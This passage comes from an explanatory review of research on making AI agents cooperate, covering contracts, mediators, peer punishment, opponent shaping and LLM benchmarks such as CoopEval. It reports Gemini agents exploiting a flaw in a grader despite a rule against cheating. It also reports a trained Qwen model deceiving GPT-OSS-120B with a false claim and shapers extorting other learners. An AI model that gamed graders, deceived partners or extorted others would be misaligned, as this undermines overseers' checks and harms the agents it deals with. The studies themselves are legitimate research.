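Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better by 2 if the partner delegates too. But it gains nothing if the partner never delegates, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If the partner delegates with probability d, the advantage is 2d, and learners that rarely try delegating will be slow to discover it. The contract doesn't have this weakness once both agents have signed, because cooperating is then the better choice even against a defector. In Ivanov and colleagues' version of the game, agents did learn to delegate about 96% of the time. The mediator, which was also learning, cooperated for both agents 98% of the time when both delegated.

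A mediator that only maximises the total reward of the agents it acts for can drive agents away. Ivanov and colleagues showed this with a game in which mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. The second agent can also sacrifice its own reward to give the first agent 5. The mediator learned to choose this sacrifice because the total of 5 is higher than the 4 from mutual cooperation. The second agent then refused to delegate, and both agents returned to mutual defection.

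They therefore trained the mediator under a constraint called incentive compatibility, which requires that each agent get at least as much by delegating as by staying out. The mediator then chose mutual cooperation 60% of the time and the sacrifice 40% of the time, which gave the second agent about 1.2. Both agents almost always delegated, and together they got about 4.35. A contract could in principle raise that total to 5, since the first agent could pay the second for its sacrifice.

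Larger groups need another constraint, because agents can stay out and benefit from the cooperation of those who delegate. Suppose three agents can each contribute 1 to a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally among all three. If all contribute, each makes a profit of 1. If only two contribute, they make ⅓ each and the third makes 4/3, so the third does better by staying out. The encouragement constraint requires that an agent get no more by staying out than by joining. When only two agents have delegated, the mediator can satisfy this constraint by contributing for each of them only 75% of the time. This cuts the outsider's expected profit to ¾ × 4/3 = 1, the same as it would get by joining.

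The trained mediator came close to this solution, contributing 77% of the time. On a scale where 1 is full cooperation, the group's reward rose from 0.65 without the constraints to 0.89 with them. With 25 agents, it rose from 0.01 to 0.82. To enforce the constraints, Ivanov and colleagues gave each one a weight in the mediator's objective and raised that weight whenever agents would have done better by not using the mediator.

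Longer commitments also make more agreements possible. In a game with two rounds, mutual cooperation gave one agent a payoff of -1 in the first round and 2 in the second. This agent delegated to the mediator in the first round only 1% of the time when agents could delegate one round at a time, but 99% of the time when they had to commit for both rounds, because the gain outweighed the loss. The drawback is that a longer commitment leaves an agent stuck for longer with a mediator that serves it badly.

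### Which institutions work for language models

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared contracts and mediators with repeated play and with reputation. They used language-model agents and four games:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Mutual cooperation gives each agent 2 and mutual defection gives each 1. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0.
- **Traveler's Dilemma.** Two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each therefore gains by slightly undercutting the other.
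- **Trust Game.** One agent decides whether to invest more money with a partner, who will quadruple it. The partner decides whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does.
- **Public Goods.** Three agents decide whether to contribute to a fund that grows by half and is then split equally. Each ends up with 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if none do.

Under repetition, agents met the same partners each round and saw what had happened in the last three rounds. Under reputation, partners changed every round, and agents saw either their new partner's recent record or a fuller history that included the records of that partner's earlier partners. For mediators and contracts, each agent wrote a proposal, the group voted, and the agents then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

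Tewolde and colleagues proved that repetition, reputation with a full enough history, mediators and contracts can all sustain cooperation among rational agents in these games. They also showed that defection can still be an equilibrium with any of these in place. Theory therefore doesn't predict which institution will work best in practice.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues told each to maximise its own points and generally ran every combination of models three times. The table gives average payoffs, with the values for full defection and full cooperation in brackets. The overall score puts all four games on a scale from 0 (full defection) to 1 (full cooperation).

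| Institution | Prisoner's Dilemma (1–2) | Traveler's Dilemma (2–5) | Trust Game (4–10) | Public Goods (1–1.5) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 2.19 | 4.56 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 1.36 | 2.07 | 6.55 | 1.05 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 1.41 | 2.12 | 8.00 | 1.09 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 1.77 | 3.08 | 9.31 | 1.17 | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 1.83 | 4.00 | 8.83 | 1.24 | 0.70 |
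| Contract | 1.84 | 4.13 | 8.67 | 1.44 | 0.80 |

Contracts ranked first overall, but repetition did best in the Trust Game, where most models had trouble writing a contract that made cooperation worthwhile. Contracts outperformed mediators partly because the weaker models GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, even when the winning mediator would have benefited them.

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common. Without an institution, the overall score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it rose to at least 0.99. Competition therefore reinforced cooperation when the rules rewarded it. The researchers did not run this simulation for reputation.

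The two Gemini models did best overall and GPT-4o did worst. Without an institution, GPT-4o was the only model that cooperated regularly, and the others took advantage of it. Contracts also benefited some models more than others. In Public Goods with contracts, Claude's average payoff was 0.85, less than the 1 it would have received if nobody had contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78, more than it would have received under full cooperation. Both figures varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, a problem that usually disappeared once less cooperative models became rare.

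Tewolde and colleagues also tested a Stag Hunt, where agents need assurance more than payment. GPT-4o and Qwen averaged about 3.5 out of 5 with contracts, about the same as with no institution, but at least 4.6 with a mediator. The researchers suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may write better contracts or find better ways to exploit them.

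### When agents punish one another

Without an enforcer, agents can still punish defectors themselves, but punishing usually lowers the punisher's reward too. Suppose a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma can give up 0.5 in reward to take 2 away from a partner that has defected. The defector's reward falls from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, so the threat should deter it. But carrying out the threat lowers the cooperator's reward from 0 to −0.5. In a single round, a selfish agent would not punish, and a partner that knows this can ignore the threat.

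If the game continues, the punisher may recover what it lost by punishing, since it gains 3 each time its partner switches to cooperation. In a larger group, everyone shares that gain. If ten agents share a gain of 3 equally, each gets 0.3, which is less than the 0.5 an agent loses by punishing. Every agent would then prefer that another agent do the punishing. This is the second-order free-rider problem, and even an agent that always cooperates contributes to it if it never punishes.

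In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents for punishing in line with their group. Agents could punish one another by firing a beam, and all had access to a record of when agents had punished others and when they had held back. Each agent used this record to train a neural-network classifier to predict whether the group would punish what the agent sees. The agent received a bonus for punishing when the predicted probability was at least 50%, and lost twice that amount for punishing when it was lower.

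The bonus is a form of reward shaping, so these agents are not purely selfish. But the designer doesn't have to decide which behaviour is wrong. The agents learn that from one another, starting with whatever they happened to punish early in training.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the method in two games. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents plant red, green and blue berries, and each colour grows faster as its share of the field increases. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half prefer green. To do well, the group must agree on a colour and stop agents from eating without planting. The second game is a version of Cleanup with two kinds of waste, in which apples grow best when agents concentrate on cleaning one kind. In both games, an agent's colour shows what it last planted or cleaned, and the agent can turn grey when it eats, so free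 riders are easy to recognise.

Groups with the classifier earned more than ordinary learners in both games, even after counting the harm from punishment. They punished about as often in the berry game and more often in the cleaning game, so the improvement came from punishing different behaviour. However, some groups happened to favour blue berries early on, and punishment then stabilised that choice even though no agent preferred blue.

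Agents that learned only from punishments they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the public record. Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop training the classifier after 50 million steps, because otherwise the early gains disappeared. One possible reason is that agents forgot how to respond to offences once punishment had made them rare.

### Why a pointless rule can help

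Agents also have little chance to learn enforcement when offences are rare. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) describes agents that gather berries, some of them poisonous. The poison acts after a delay, so an agent struggles to tell which berry made it ill. A taboo on the poisonous berry helps the group because punishment comes straight after eating it, which makes the connection easier to learn.

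Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, helped agents learn to punish violations and obey the rules. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), the later version of this work, concludes that apparently pointless rules can indirectly improve a group's welfare in this way.

The pointless rule probably helps because it gives agents more practice. If agents eat a poisonous berry 10 times in an episode and a forbidden harmless one 40 times, the extra rule gives them five times as many chances to learn to recognise an offender, aim the beam and avoid being punished themselves. These skills are useful for enforcing both rules. But agents also give up harmless food and spend time punishing one another, so a pointless rule is worthwhile only if better enforcement of the useful rule outweighs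 these losses.

### Enforcement without a bonus

Language-model agents sometimes enforce rules even when nobody rewards them for it. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports on an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. The agents all ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and could exchange messages and study accepted proofs in a shared library. Their instructions forbade cheating, but only an automatic grader enforced this.

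The agents legitimately solved 37 problems in about an hour. Then one found a flaw in the grader, and the method of exploiting it spread through the library in 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, while about a quarter started auditing, boycotting or filing complaints. The agents that responded this way seem to have accepted some of the burden of enforcement, which a purely selfish agent would leave to others.

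The evidence is limited, since it comes from one run with copies of a single model. The agents were also defending a rule from their instructions, so the run doesn't show that a group can develop a useful norm by itself. More agents objected than cheated, but the cheating still spread. Complaints need someone with the power to act on them, and nobody filled that role here or in the vending-machine games, where management never intervened.

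### What each institution requires

All these institutions depend on verifying what agents did, on someone to enforce the consequences, and on identities that last long enough for enforcement to work.

| Institution | What someone must verify | Who enforces it | How long identities must last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | The actions or results that trigger payments | Whoever can transfer the agents' rewards | Until the agents have paid |
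| Mediator | Which agents have delegated | The mediator, by acting in their place | Until the commitment ends |
| Peer punishment | Who broke the norm | The other agents | Until someone has punished the offender |

Larger payments can make up for imperfect verification, up to the limit of what agents can pay. If an enforcer detects a share d of defections, a lone defector pays dx on average, so x must exceed 1/d. When the enforcer catches half of all defections, for example, x must be above 2. If agents can't pay more than the 4 they earn by defecting alone, no contract of this kind works if the enforcer catches a quarter of defections or fewer.

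In training, a designer can enforce a contract by changing the agents' rewards. Agents that control their own money could refuse to pay, and a lone defector would then keep its payoff of 4. To prevent this, each agent can deposit 1.5 with a third party before playing. The deposit also prevents an agent from escaping its debt by returning under a new name. Similarly, a mediator needs control over the agents' actions, because an agent could otherwise claim to delegate and then defect. Ivanov and colleagues had a central program act for the agents and suggested that cryptography might offer an alternative.

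Peer punishment needs no central authority, but agents must be able to recognise offenders. In Vinitsky and colleagues' games, an agent's colour shows what work it did last, so others can punish it without knowing its name or history. Agents that communicate online have no such marker, and one that can change accounts freely can avoid punishment.

An enforcer also has to decide which agreements to uphold. A contract that enforced the drinks sellers' price floor, for example, would have kept prices high for customers. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could support this kind of collusion, so an enforcer should check how a contract affects people outside the group before upholding it.

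## Training agents to take each other's learning into account

Shaped rewards, payments, contracts and fines all change what an agent gains by cooperating. A designer can instead leave every agent selfish and change how it learns. An independent learner ignores how its behaviour affects what its partner learns. An agent that uses opponent shaping takes that effect into account when choosing how to act. Researchers call the other agent an "opponent" even when it could be a partner.

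### When reciprocity pays

Suppose an agent repeatedly plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, with no known last round, against a partner that uses Tit-for-Tat. Let γ be the agent's discount factor. If the agent defects once and then goes back to cooperating, it gains 1 now. In the next round its partner defects, and the agent gets 0 instead of 3, a discounted loss of 3γ. Cooperating throughout is therefore at least as good once γ reaches one third.

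Defecting forever has the same threshold. It earns 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + γ/(1 − γ), while steady cooperation earns 3/(1 − γ). The totals are equal at γ = ⅓. At γ = 0.9, cooperation earns 30 and defection 13.

Learning algorithms usually run with discount factors far above one third, yet independent learners still tend to defect. The calculation assumed a partner that already reciprocates, and a new partner with a random policy seldom does. Let a be the probability that the partner cooperates after the agent has cooperated, and b the probability that it cooperates after the agent has defected. Cooperating costs the agent 1 now and raises the chance of cooperation in the next round by a − b, so it pays only if

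3γ(a − b) > 1.

With γ = 0.96, the gap between a and b must exceed about 0.35. If both are drawn at random between 0 and 1, only about one partner in five meets this condition. Against the rest, the agent learns to defect whatever its partner does. Because the agent doesn't reciprocate, the partner learns to defect too, and any gap it started with disappears. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, so neither agent has a reason to stop defecting unless the other does too.

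*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) measured how often this happens. In its version of the game, each agent gets −1 when both cooperate and −2 when both defect, so cooperating with Tit-for-Tat is at least as good as defecting once γ reaches one half. The independent learners used γ = 0.96 and the exact slope of their own reward. Over 50 runs they averaged −1.98, which is almost pure defection.

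### The LOLA update

The remedy that Foerster and colleagues proposed, called LOLA after the title of their paper, adds one term to the ordinary learning rule. Let x stand for the agent's policy and y for its partner's. The derivation has three steps:

1. Assume that the partner is an independent learner with step size η. Its next change will be Δy = η ∂V₂/∂y.
2. Estimate the agent's own reward after that change. For a small step, it is about V₁ + Δy · ∂V₁/∂y.
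3. Find the slope of this estimate in x, allowing for the fact that Δy depends on x.

The result is

∂V₁/∂x + η · (∂V₁/∂y) · (∂²V₂/∂x∂y).

An independent learner follows only the first part. The second part is the shaping term, which multiplies what the agent gains from a change in its partner's policy by how much the agent can influence that change. Foerster and colleagues leave out a further term, which arises because ∂V₁/∂y may itself depend on x. Baumann and colleagues' planner predicts learning in a similar way, but uses the prediction to set payments.

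Step 3 distinguishes shaping from forecasting. An agent that only forecasts predicts its partner's next policy and prepares the best response to it. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) stresses that LOLA treats the partner's learning step as a function of the agent's own policy, so the agent can steer the step by changing that policy.

In a single round of the running example, the agent cannot influence its partner's learning. The partner's reward is V₂ = 1 − q + 3p, so its slope in q is −1 whatever p is, and ∂²V₂/∂p∂q = 0. The agent would gain 3 from its partner's cooperation, but LOLA's extra term multiplies that gain by this zero derivative, so LOLA gives the same slope of −1 as independent learning. The term is zero because greed and fear are equal here. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma where they differed, it would not be zero, but the partner's slope would still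 be negative at every p, and a partner that follows that slope would still end up defecting.

Shaping needs policies that react to the past. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability a after its partner cooperates and b after its partner defects, while the partner cooperates with probability q in every round. Over a long game without discounting, the agent cooperates in a share b + (a − b)q of the rounds. The slope of the partner's average reward in q is then

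−1 + 3(a − b).

The agent now controls its partner's incentive. With a = b = q = ½ and η = 0.1, an independent learner finds a slope of −½ in both a and b, so it learns to cooperate less after either move. The shaping term adds 0.1 × 3 × 3 = 0.9 to the slope in a and subtracts 0.9 from the slope in b, giving +0.4 and −1.4. The LOLA agent therefore learns to answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, as Tit-for-Tat does, although it still maximizes only its own reward.

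Two LOLA agents in Foerster and colleagues' experiment averaged a payoff of −1.06, close to the −1 of full cooperation. They played Tit-for-Tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 21% for independent learners. When the agents had to estimate the slopes from play, they averaged −1.17.

An agent also had good reason to switch to LOLA even if its partner didn't. Two independent learners got −1.99 each. If one switched, it got −1.28 and its partner got −1.54. If both switched, each got −1.04. A more elaborate agent that assumed its partner was using LOLA did no better against a LOLA agent than an ordinary LOLA agent did. It got −1.17, and its partner got −1.14.

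Foerster and colleagues also tried the Coin Game, in which a red agent and a blue agent each get 1 point for picking up any coin, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2. LOLA agents picked up their own colour about 80% of the time, while independent learners took coins regardless of colour.

### What LOLA has to know

To use LOLA, an agent must know its partner's policy, rewards and learning rule. It can estimate the policy by watching its partner's actions, but when agents did this in the Coin Game, the share of matching coins fell to about 60%. The method also looks only a step or so ahead, and it relies on second derivatives, which are noisy when an agent has to estimate them. Piche and colleagues note that the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules LOLA out for language models.

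Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* that when both agents use LOLA, each wrongly treats the other as an independent learner. Correcting this assumption leads to an infinite regress, because each agent would have to take into account that the other is taking its learning into account, and so on.

Their alternative, M-FOS, turns shaping into an ordinary learning problem in a larger game, where each step is a whole episode of the original game. The agent's action is its choice of policy for the next episode, and its reward is what it earns in that episode. Between episodes, the partner updates its policy in its own way. By maximising its total reward over 100 such updates, the agent can learn how its behaviour affects its partner without a formula for the partner's learning or any second derivatives. In the matrix games, though, the agent still observes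 the partner's policy.

### How extortion works

Against independent learners, M-FOS learned extortion, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. It makes cooperation the partner's best response but gives the larger share to the agent that uses it.

The running example needs only a small change to Tit-for-Tat. Suppose the extorter never cooperates after a defection and cooperates 60% of the time after its partner has cooperated. Average rewards over a long game are:

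| Partner's behaviour | Extorter | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates half the time | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Always cooperates | 3.4 | 1.8 |

The partner does best by always cooperating, but whatever it does, the extorter gains three times as much over mutual defection as the partner does. Tit-for-Tat, which answers every cooperation with cooperation, would divide the gain equally. The selfish agent has no reason to be that generous, because its partner will cooperate as long as the gap between a and b exceeds one third, and widening the gap further reduces the agent's reward.

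Two such extorters do badly together because each cooperates at most 60% as often as the other, so cooperation dies out and both get 1 point. But each faces a partner that rewards cooperation, since a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and gets back 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. If they keep learning, both should cooperate more. However, if they also learn to cooperate after defections, the gap between how often each cooperates after its partner cooperates and after its partner defects can shrink below one third, and defecting earns more again.

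*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) found this pattern in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with exactly calculated rewards. An agent that took its partner's learning into account learned to extort an independent learner, even when it started from pure defection. Two agents that had learned to extort became cooperative when they trained against each other. Lu and colleagues had used the same sequence as a training schedule, first pairing M-FOS agents with independent learners and then gradually replacing those learners with other M-FOS agents.

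Groups that contained both independent and learning-aware agents reached cooperation, while groups made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Learning-aware agents have a reason to stop defecting when some of their partners are independent learners, because those partners respond to being shaped. Cooperation also requires other learning-aware partners, which resist extortion and so give these agents a reason to abandon it.

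This also helps to explain why LOLA works. When a LOLA agent looks a few steps ahead, its simulated partner stays close to the real one, which is itself a shaper, so both pressures are present. With many steps, the simulated partner becomes more like an ordinary independent learner, and only the pressure to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed that LOLA agents with many look-ahead steps earned little. The two agents were trying to extort each other rather than defecting unconditionally, since a policy trained with 20 steps still extorted a new independent learner.

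For games too large for exact calculation, Meulemans and colleagues derived a learning rule called COALA-PG. Independent learners usually update after a batch of games played in parallel, so one action changes the partner's update and, through it, every game that follows. COALA-PG credits the action with its share of all those later rewards. The researchers argue that M-FOS gives too much weight to the current game. When they trained the same network with the M-FOS rule in a mixed group, the whole group defected. COALA-PG agents cooperated with one another. They also cooperated in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup in which agents can freeze each other with a beam, where they divided the cleaning more fairly and used the beam less than agents trained with earlier methods.

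### Cooperation from varied partners

These methods need two kinds of agent, one that updates quickly and one that watches those updates over a longer period. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that one kind can be enough if its partners vary. The paper's agents are recurrent networks that read the full history of a game. They can adapt to a partner during the game without changing their weights, which is called in-context learning.

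Each game lasted 100 rounds, with a reward of 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 2 for defecting alone and −1 for cooperating alone. A learner played half its games against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. A fixed strategy was a list of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learner had to work out which kind of partner it had from the partner's moves.

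Weis and colleagues tried two learning algorithms, and with both, over ten random seeds, the learners learned to cooperate with each other. One was A2C, a standard method that each agent used to increase its own reward. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement, trains a network to predict the actions, observations and rewards of a game. The agent then uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours the actions that lead to more reward.

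Two changes to the set-up each led to mutual defection:

- **Naming the partner.** At the start of each game, the researchers gave the learner its partner's five probabilities, or told it that the partner was another learner.
- **Removing the fixed strategies.** The learner trained only against one other learner.

In both cases the agents no longer needed to discover whom they were playing. Weis and colleagues conclude that cooperation depended on that need, because a partner can influence an agent that adapts to it during a game. The second change was an imperfect test for Predictive Policy Improvement, since the researchers also replaced its initial training data, from games between fixed strategies, with random moves. But A2C had no such initial training and collapsed too, so the missing data cannot be the whole explanation.

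They then reproduced the process one stage at a time with Predictive Policy Improvement:

1. **Adaptation.** An agent trained only against random fixed strategies learned to identify a strategy within a game and switch to the best response.
2. **Extortion.** The researchers froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to push it into cooperating on unfair terms and took the larger share of the reward.
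3. **Cooperation.** Two agents that had learned to extort in this way then trained against each other. Each drew more cooperation from the other during a game, and training reinforced the change.

The same agents play both roles that earlier methods separated. During a game they adapt quickly and can be extorted, and over many games their weights change slowly in response to how others adapt. Partway through the full experiment, learners tried to extort each other in the opening rounds and cooperated more later in the game. They mostly defected once they recognised that another player was using a fixed strategy that did not reciprocate.

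The last stage was less reliable with A2C. Pairs of extorters at first moved towards cooperation, but some fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. They also tuned A2C's settings for each experiment and reported the best results, so their work shows that standard learning can reach cooperation this way, but not how often it would without tuning.

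### Shaping with language models

Language models already adapt to what they read, but ordinary training on their own rewards still made Piche and colleagues' models greedy. To prevent this, Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment, a form of opponent shaping that needs no second derivatives. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's usual behaviour in the same situation. Ordinary training reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

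A₁ + βγH · A₂,

where A₂ is the partner's advantage, β is a weight that the designer chooses, and H is the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages in the game, with older ones counting less.

In the running example, the formula favours cooperation when βγH is above one third. This is the same threshold as for a fixed weight on the partner's reward, but here the weight depends on how the game has gone. An agent that has been doing well helps its partner, but if it has been doing badly, H is negative and the formula reinforces actions that hurt the partner. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* extends the formula to larger groups by adding one such term for each of the other agents.

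Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters this way. The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split, a coin-dividing game. Greedy agents earn 27.5 with each other, and agents trained on the summed reward earn 49.9.

| Partner of the Advantage Alignment agent | Agent | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Another agent of the same kind | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Agent trained on the summed reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |
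| Greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |

A greedy agent could barely exploit these agents, whereas unconditional cooperators had scored only 17.5 against it. The agents also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators. When Piche and colleagues froze one of the agents and trained a new selfish model against it, the new model learned to cooperate. A model trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, learned to exploit it. The trained model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this.

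The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and an Olmo model trained with the same settings broke down in all three runs, producing malformed text. Each agent also needs access to the other's advantages during training, though not afterward, so the method suits a single developer better than rival companies.

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted M-FOS instead. They paired two copies of a small Gemma model for five episodes of 20 rounds. One copy updated after every episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after all five, and its prompt contained the latest moves and a count of every outcome so far. Without a shaper, both copies learned to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and scored 1 each. The shaper steered its partner into outcomes it could exploit, and did the same in Chicken and in a zero-sum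 game. In the Stag Hunt, where its interests matched its partner's, it steered both towards the better outcome. Garcia Segura and colleagues warn that anyone who can influence what a deployed model learns from could use such methods against it.

### Taking the partner's seat

Most of these methods need information about the partner during training. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own reward and what it sees its partner do. Its agents reason from what they would earn in the partner's place, as do the agents that Mohamed and colleagues trained to estimate one another's rewards.

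An agent learns a function Q that predicts its total future reward from its own action and its partner's. It also learns to predict how the partner will respond to each action it might take. It then evaluates the same function with the two actions exchanged, as if it were sitting in the partner's seat:

Q(own action, partner's action) + α · Q(partner's predicted action, own action).

Morri and colleagues used the same payoffs as the running example. If the partner's response stays the same, cooperation is again the better choice when the weight, here called α, is above one third. Changing the plus sign to a minus gives a second policy meant to hurt the partner.

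The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how far its partner's actions fall short of what it would expect from a cooperator. When the total passes a limit, the agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the total and cooperates again. The agent resembles the hand-built conditional cooperators of earlier research, but it can learn both policies while it plays.

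The switch is indispensable. An agent that used only the cooperative policy got 0.7 a round against a selfish learner trained with the standard algorithm PPO, which got 3.7. Joint rewards with switching were:

| Game | Two PPO learners | Switching agent trained beforehand, with PPO | Switching agent learning during play, with PPO | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
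| Stag Hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

With a total of 5.99, there can be almost no extortion, because an extorter has to defect some of the time. The agent's cooperative policy gives weight to its partner's reward, so the agent aims for full cooperation, whereas a purely selfish shaper would aim for the largest share.

Two agents that take the partner's seat in this way also reached the best total when their payoffs were quite different, as long as both still faced a Prisoner's Dilemma. Punishment was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, because the main problem there is dividing the work. The switching agent tried to freeze its PPO partner about twice as often as the purely cooperative agent did, and the pair's total was 16 instead of 18, though the spread between runs was wide enough to account for the difference. So far the method handles only two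 agents, because in a larger group it would be harder for an agent to tell whom to punish. One of its published formulas also averages over the partner's true policy, which seems to conflict with the claim that the agent doesn't need that policy.

### Does this teach agents to extort?

A designer who wants cooperation may reasonably object to training agents to shape each other's learning, because shapers extort ordinary learners. Most agents in use today are not shapers, so a company that trained one would profit at the expense of every ordinary learner it dealt with.

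The effect on the partner varies. LOLA's partner got −1.54, better than the −1.99 it would have got with another independent learner. In CleanUp-Lite, independent learners earned more with COALA-PG agents than with agents trained by the earlier methods. But a shaper can leave its partner worse off than mutual defection would. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), Lee, Wang and colleagues trained a system called DUOS to find a learning rule that would earn it as much as possible over a long series of matches. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that paid 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, DUOS averaged 3.96 against an independent learner, which got 0.90. The learner could have secured at least 1 by always defecting.

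By the end of those matches, the learner cooperated in 93% of rounds and DUOS in 16%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the first match onwards, the learner cooperated in only 14% of rounds. DUOS had drawn the learner into cooperating by continually changing its behaviour.

Defenders of opponent shaping reply that extortion is a stage on the way to cooperation, because extorters stop extorting when they meet each other. Experiments by Lu, Meulemans, Weis and their colleagues support this for pairs of agents that keep training against each other, mostly in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and once in CleanUp-Lite. The two studies that explain the mechanism are not fully independent, because Meulemans worked on both.

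In Lee and colleagues' tournament, shapers from separate training runs played each other. It included SHAPER, a successor to M-FOS that uses a single recurrent network, and a version of LOLA that estimates its partner's policy. M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only against independent learners.

| Pair | Average reward per round |
|---|---|
| M-FOS and SHAPER | 1.42 and 1.35 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | 1.66 and 1.53 |
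| SHAPER and LOLA | 1.92 and 1.77 |
| DUOS and SHAPER | 1.93 and 2.13 |
| DUOS and LOLA | 2.58 and 2.76 |
| DUOS and DUOS | 2.93 each |

M-FOS, SHAPER and LOLA scored between 1 and 2 with one another, far below the 3 they could have had. In Chicken, M-FOS and SHAPER both drove straight and averaged 0.06 and 0.26, when swerving would have given them 3 each. Mutual extortion did not end within 50 matches, so the reply seems to hold only for agents whose training includes other shapers. DUOS cooperated with copies of itself, including copies from other training runs, but this is weak support for the reply because Lee and colleagues rewarded cooperation directly. When DUOS trained against itself, they gave each copy the average of the two copies' rewards.

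They also tried to reproduce earlier methods before the tournament. Their reconstruction of COALA-PG learned to shape independent learners but did not reproduce the result for mixed groups, and Advantage Alignment failed in all six of their runs on the Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither method had public code for the relevant experiment, so the reconstructions may be at fault. Until someone else reproduces the original results, a designer should treat them as promising but unconfirmed.

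A designer who controls the training of every agent can train them with the mixture of partners that turned extorters into cooperators. That mixture doesn't protect other companies' independent learners, because Meulemans and colleagues' agents cooperated with other shapers but still extorted independent learners. To test for this, the designer can pair the finished agent with a fresh independent learner and record both rewards. In the running example, rewards of 3 each would indicate cooperation, while 3.4 for the agent and 1.8 for the learner would indicate extortion.

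## Redesigning the environment

A designer who can't change the agents' rewards or learning rules may still control the setting in which they meet. That includes how much there is to share, where agents can go, whom they deal with, and what they can see and say. Changes to the setting work when they alter what agents gain from defecting or make it easier to coordinate.

### Scarcity and the power to attack

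An attack takes time that an agent could have spent collecting. Suppose that in a game like Gathering, an agent gives up one apple to aim and fire, then collects an extra 0.1 apples per step while its rival is out of play. The attacker comes out ahead only if the rival is gone for more than 10 steps. With a removal time of 25 steps it gains 1.5 apples, and with 5 steps it loses 0.5. If apples are so plentiful that the agent could not collect them any faster alone, an attack gains it nothing. A designer can therefore discourage attacks by shortening the removal time or supplying more apples. Agents in Gathering attacked less under both conditions.

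Weakening agents' attacks can increase overharvesting if those attacks were limiting it, as they were among the agents that Perolat and colleagues trained. Abundance can also be temporary, because agents get better at collecting as they learn. A designer should therefore test an environment with more resources using fully trained agents.

### Walls and territories

Agents overuse a shared resource because each gets only part of the benefit of leaving some of it alone. Suppose that an apple left on the map leads to three more growing later. An agent that owns the patch waits, because it will get all three. If 12 agents share the patch equally, each can expect only a quarter of an apple from waiting, so each picks the apple now. With these numbers, waiting gets each agent more apples only if fewer than three agents share the patch.

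Perolat and colleagues found that an agent playing alone learned to harvest almost as well as possible without exhausting the apples. To see whether ownership could arise in a group, they let only one of 12 agents use the beam. That agent learned to keep the others out of one part of the map and harvested sustainably inside it. It roamed over a smaller area than the others but collected more apples. In an earlier experiment that Perolat and colleagues cite, people playing a comparable game often agreed to divide the resource into separate territories.

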